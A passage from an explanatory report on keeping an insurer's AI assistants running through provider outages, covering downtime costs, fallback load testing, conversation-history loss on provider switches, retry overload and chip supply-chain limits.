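To decide how much to spend, staff can estimate the cost of an hour without any assistant. Suppose it is $2,000, and the two suppliers share a tenth of their downtime. Both are then down at the same time for 9.5 hours a year. Removing every shared cause would reduce this to 0.9 hours and save about $17,000 a year. But the insurer's record of 20 outages is consistent with savings from $2,000 to $55,000. A remedy that removes most of the shared downtime is therefore worth buying at $1,000 a year, but not at $100,000 if its only benefit is fewer outages. For a remedy costing $20,000,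 the insurer needs a better estimate.

### Testing a fallback under load

A fallback that works for one request may fail when the whole company needs it. It also runs so rarely that its faults can stay hidden for years, as AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* warns. By the time it fails, the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works.

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested what happens when a gateway moves a conversation to another provider. The new model used the earlier information correctly in 99.2% of 750 switches when the gateway sent the whole conversation, but almost never when it sent only the latest message. A reply can therefore arrive quickly and without an error but still be useless because the model lacks the earlier conversation. The comparison does not show that competing gateways lose conversations, because the researchers, who work for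 the gateway company Metriqual, designed the worse version to discard the history.

Retries can overload the backup too. Pandey and Singh found that, with 100 conversations running at once, programs retrying at fixed intervals could keep a backup permanently over its request limit. Their *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes 100 AI agents that all retried together after a brief fault, causing a quarter of requests to fail for good. Longer and more varied waits between retries solved the problem.

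The insurer and its vendor could test the fallback in five steps:

1. Choose a busy hour, such as 9:30 on a Monday morning, and prepare old claims that staff have already checked.
2. Block the main route and send 10% of normal traffic through the fallback, then 50%, then all of it.
3. Keep it at full load for at least an hour, with every product that would use the same backup running at once.
4. Check the summaries for accuracy and missing context, and record how long each one took.
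5. Restore the main route and confirm that traffic returns to it without losing or repeating any claims.

Step 3 matters because a queue can build up slowly. If the products send 60 requests a minute and the backup account allows 40, a five-minute test leaves 100 requests waiting, which staff might not notice, but after an hour 1,200 are waiting.

Even this test cannot reproduce other companies rushing to the same provider during a real outage. If the insurer pays to reserve capacity, it should ask whether the provider must supply that capacity during a surge or only give a refund if it doesn't.

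### What one buyer cannot remove

The insurer cannot avoid TSMC by choosing a provider that uses Google's chips instead of Nvidia's, because TSMC makes both. Running a model in-house requires such chips too. But a computer the insurer already owns would keep working if chip production halted, and other customers could not compete for its capacity. A long contract for reserved capacity offers similar protection if the provider already has the computers. Either protection lasts a few years at most, because computers wear out and contracts end.

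A single buyer cannot get two leading models trained on entirely separate parts of the web, but it can make some of their shared mistakes less likely by giving both assistants the actual policy and testing them on private claims that no crawler has collected. For rules that websites often misstate, such as a state's deadline for filing a claim, a short table that staff have checked against the law would be more reliable than a third model.
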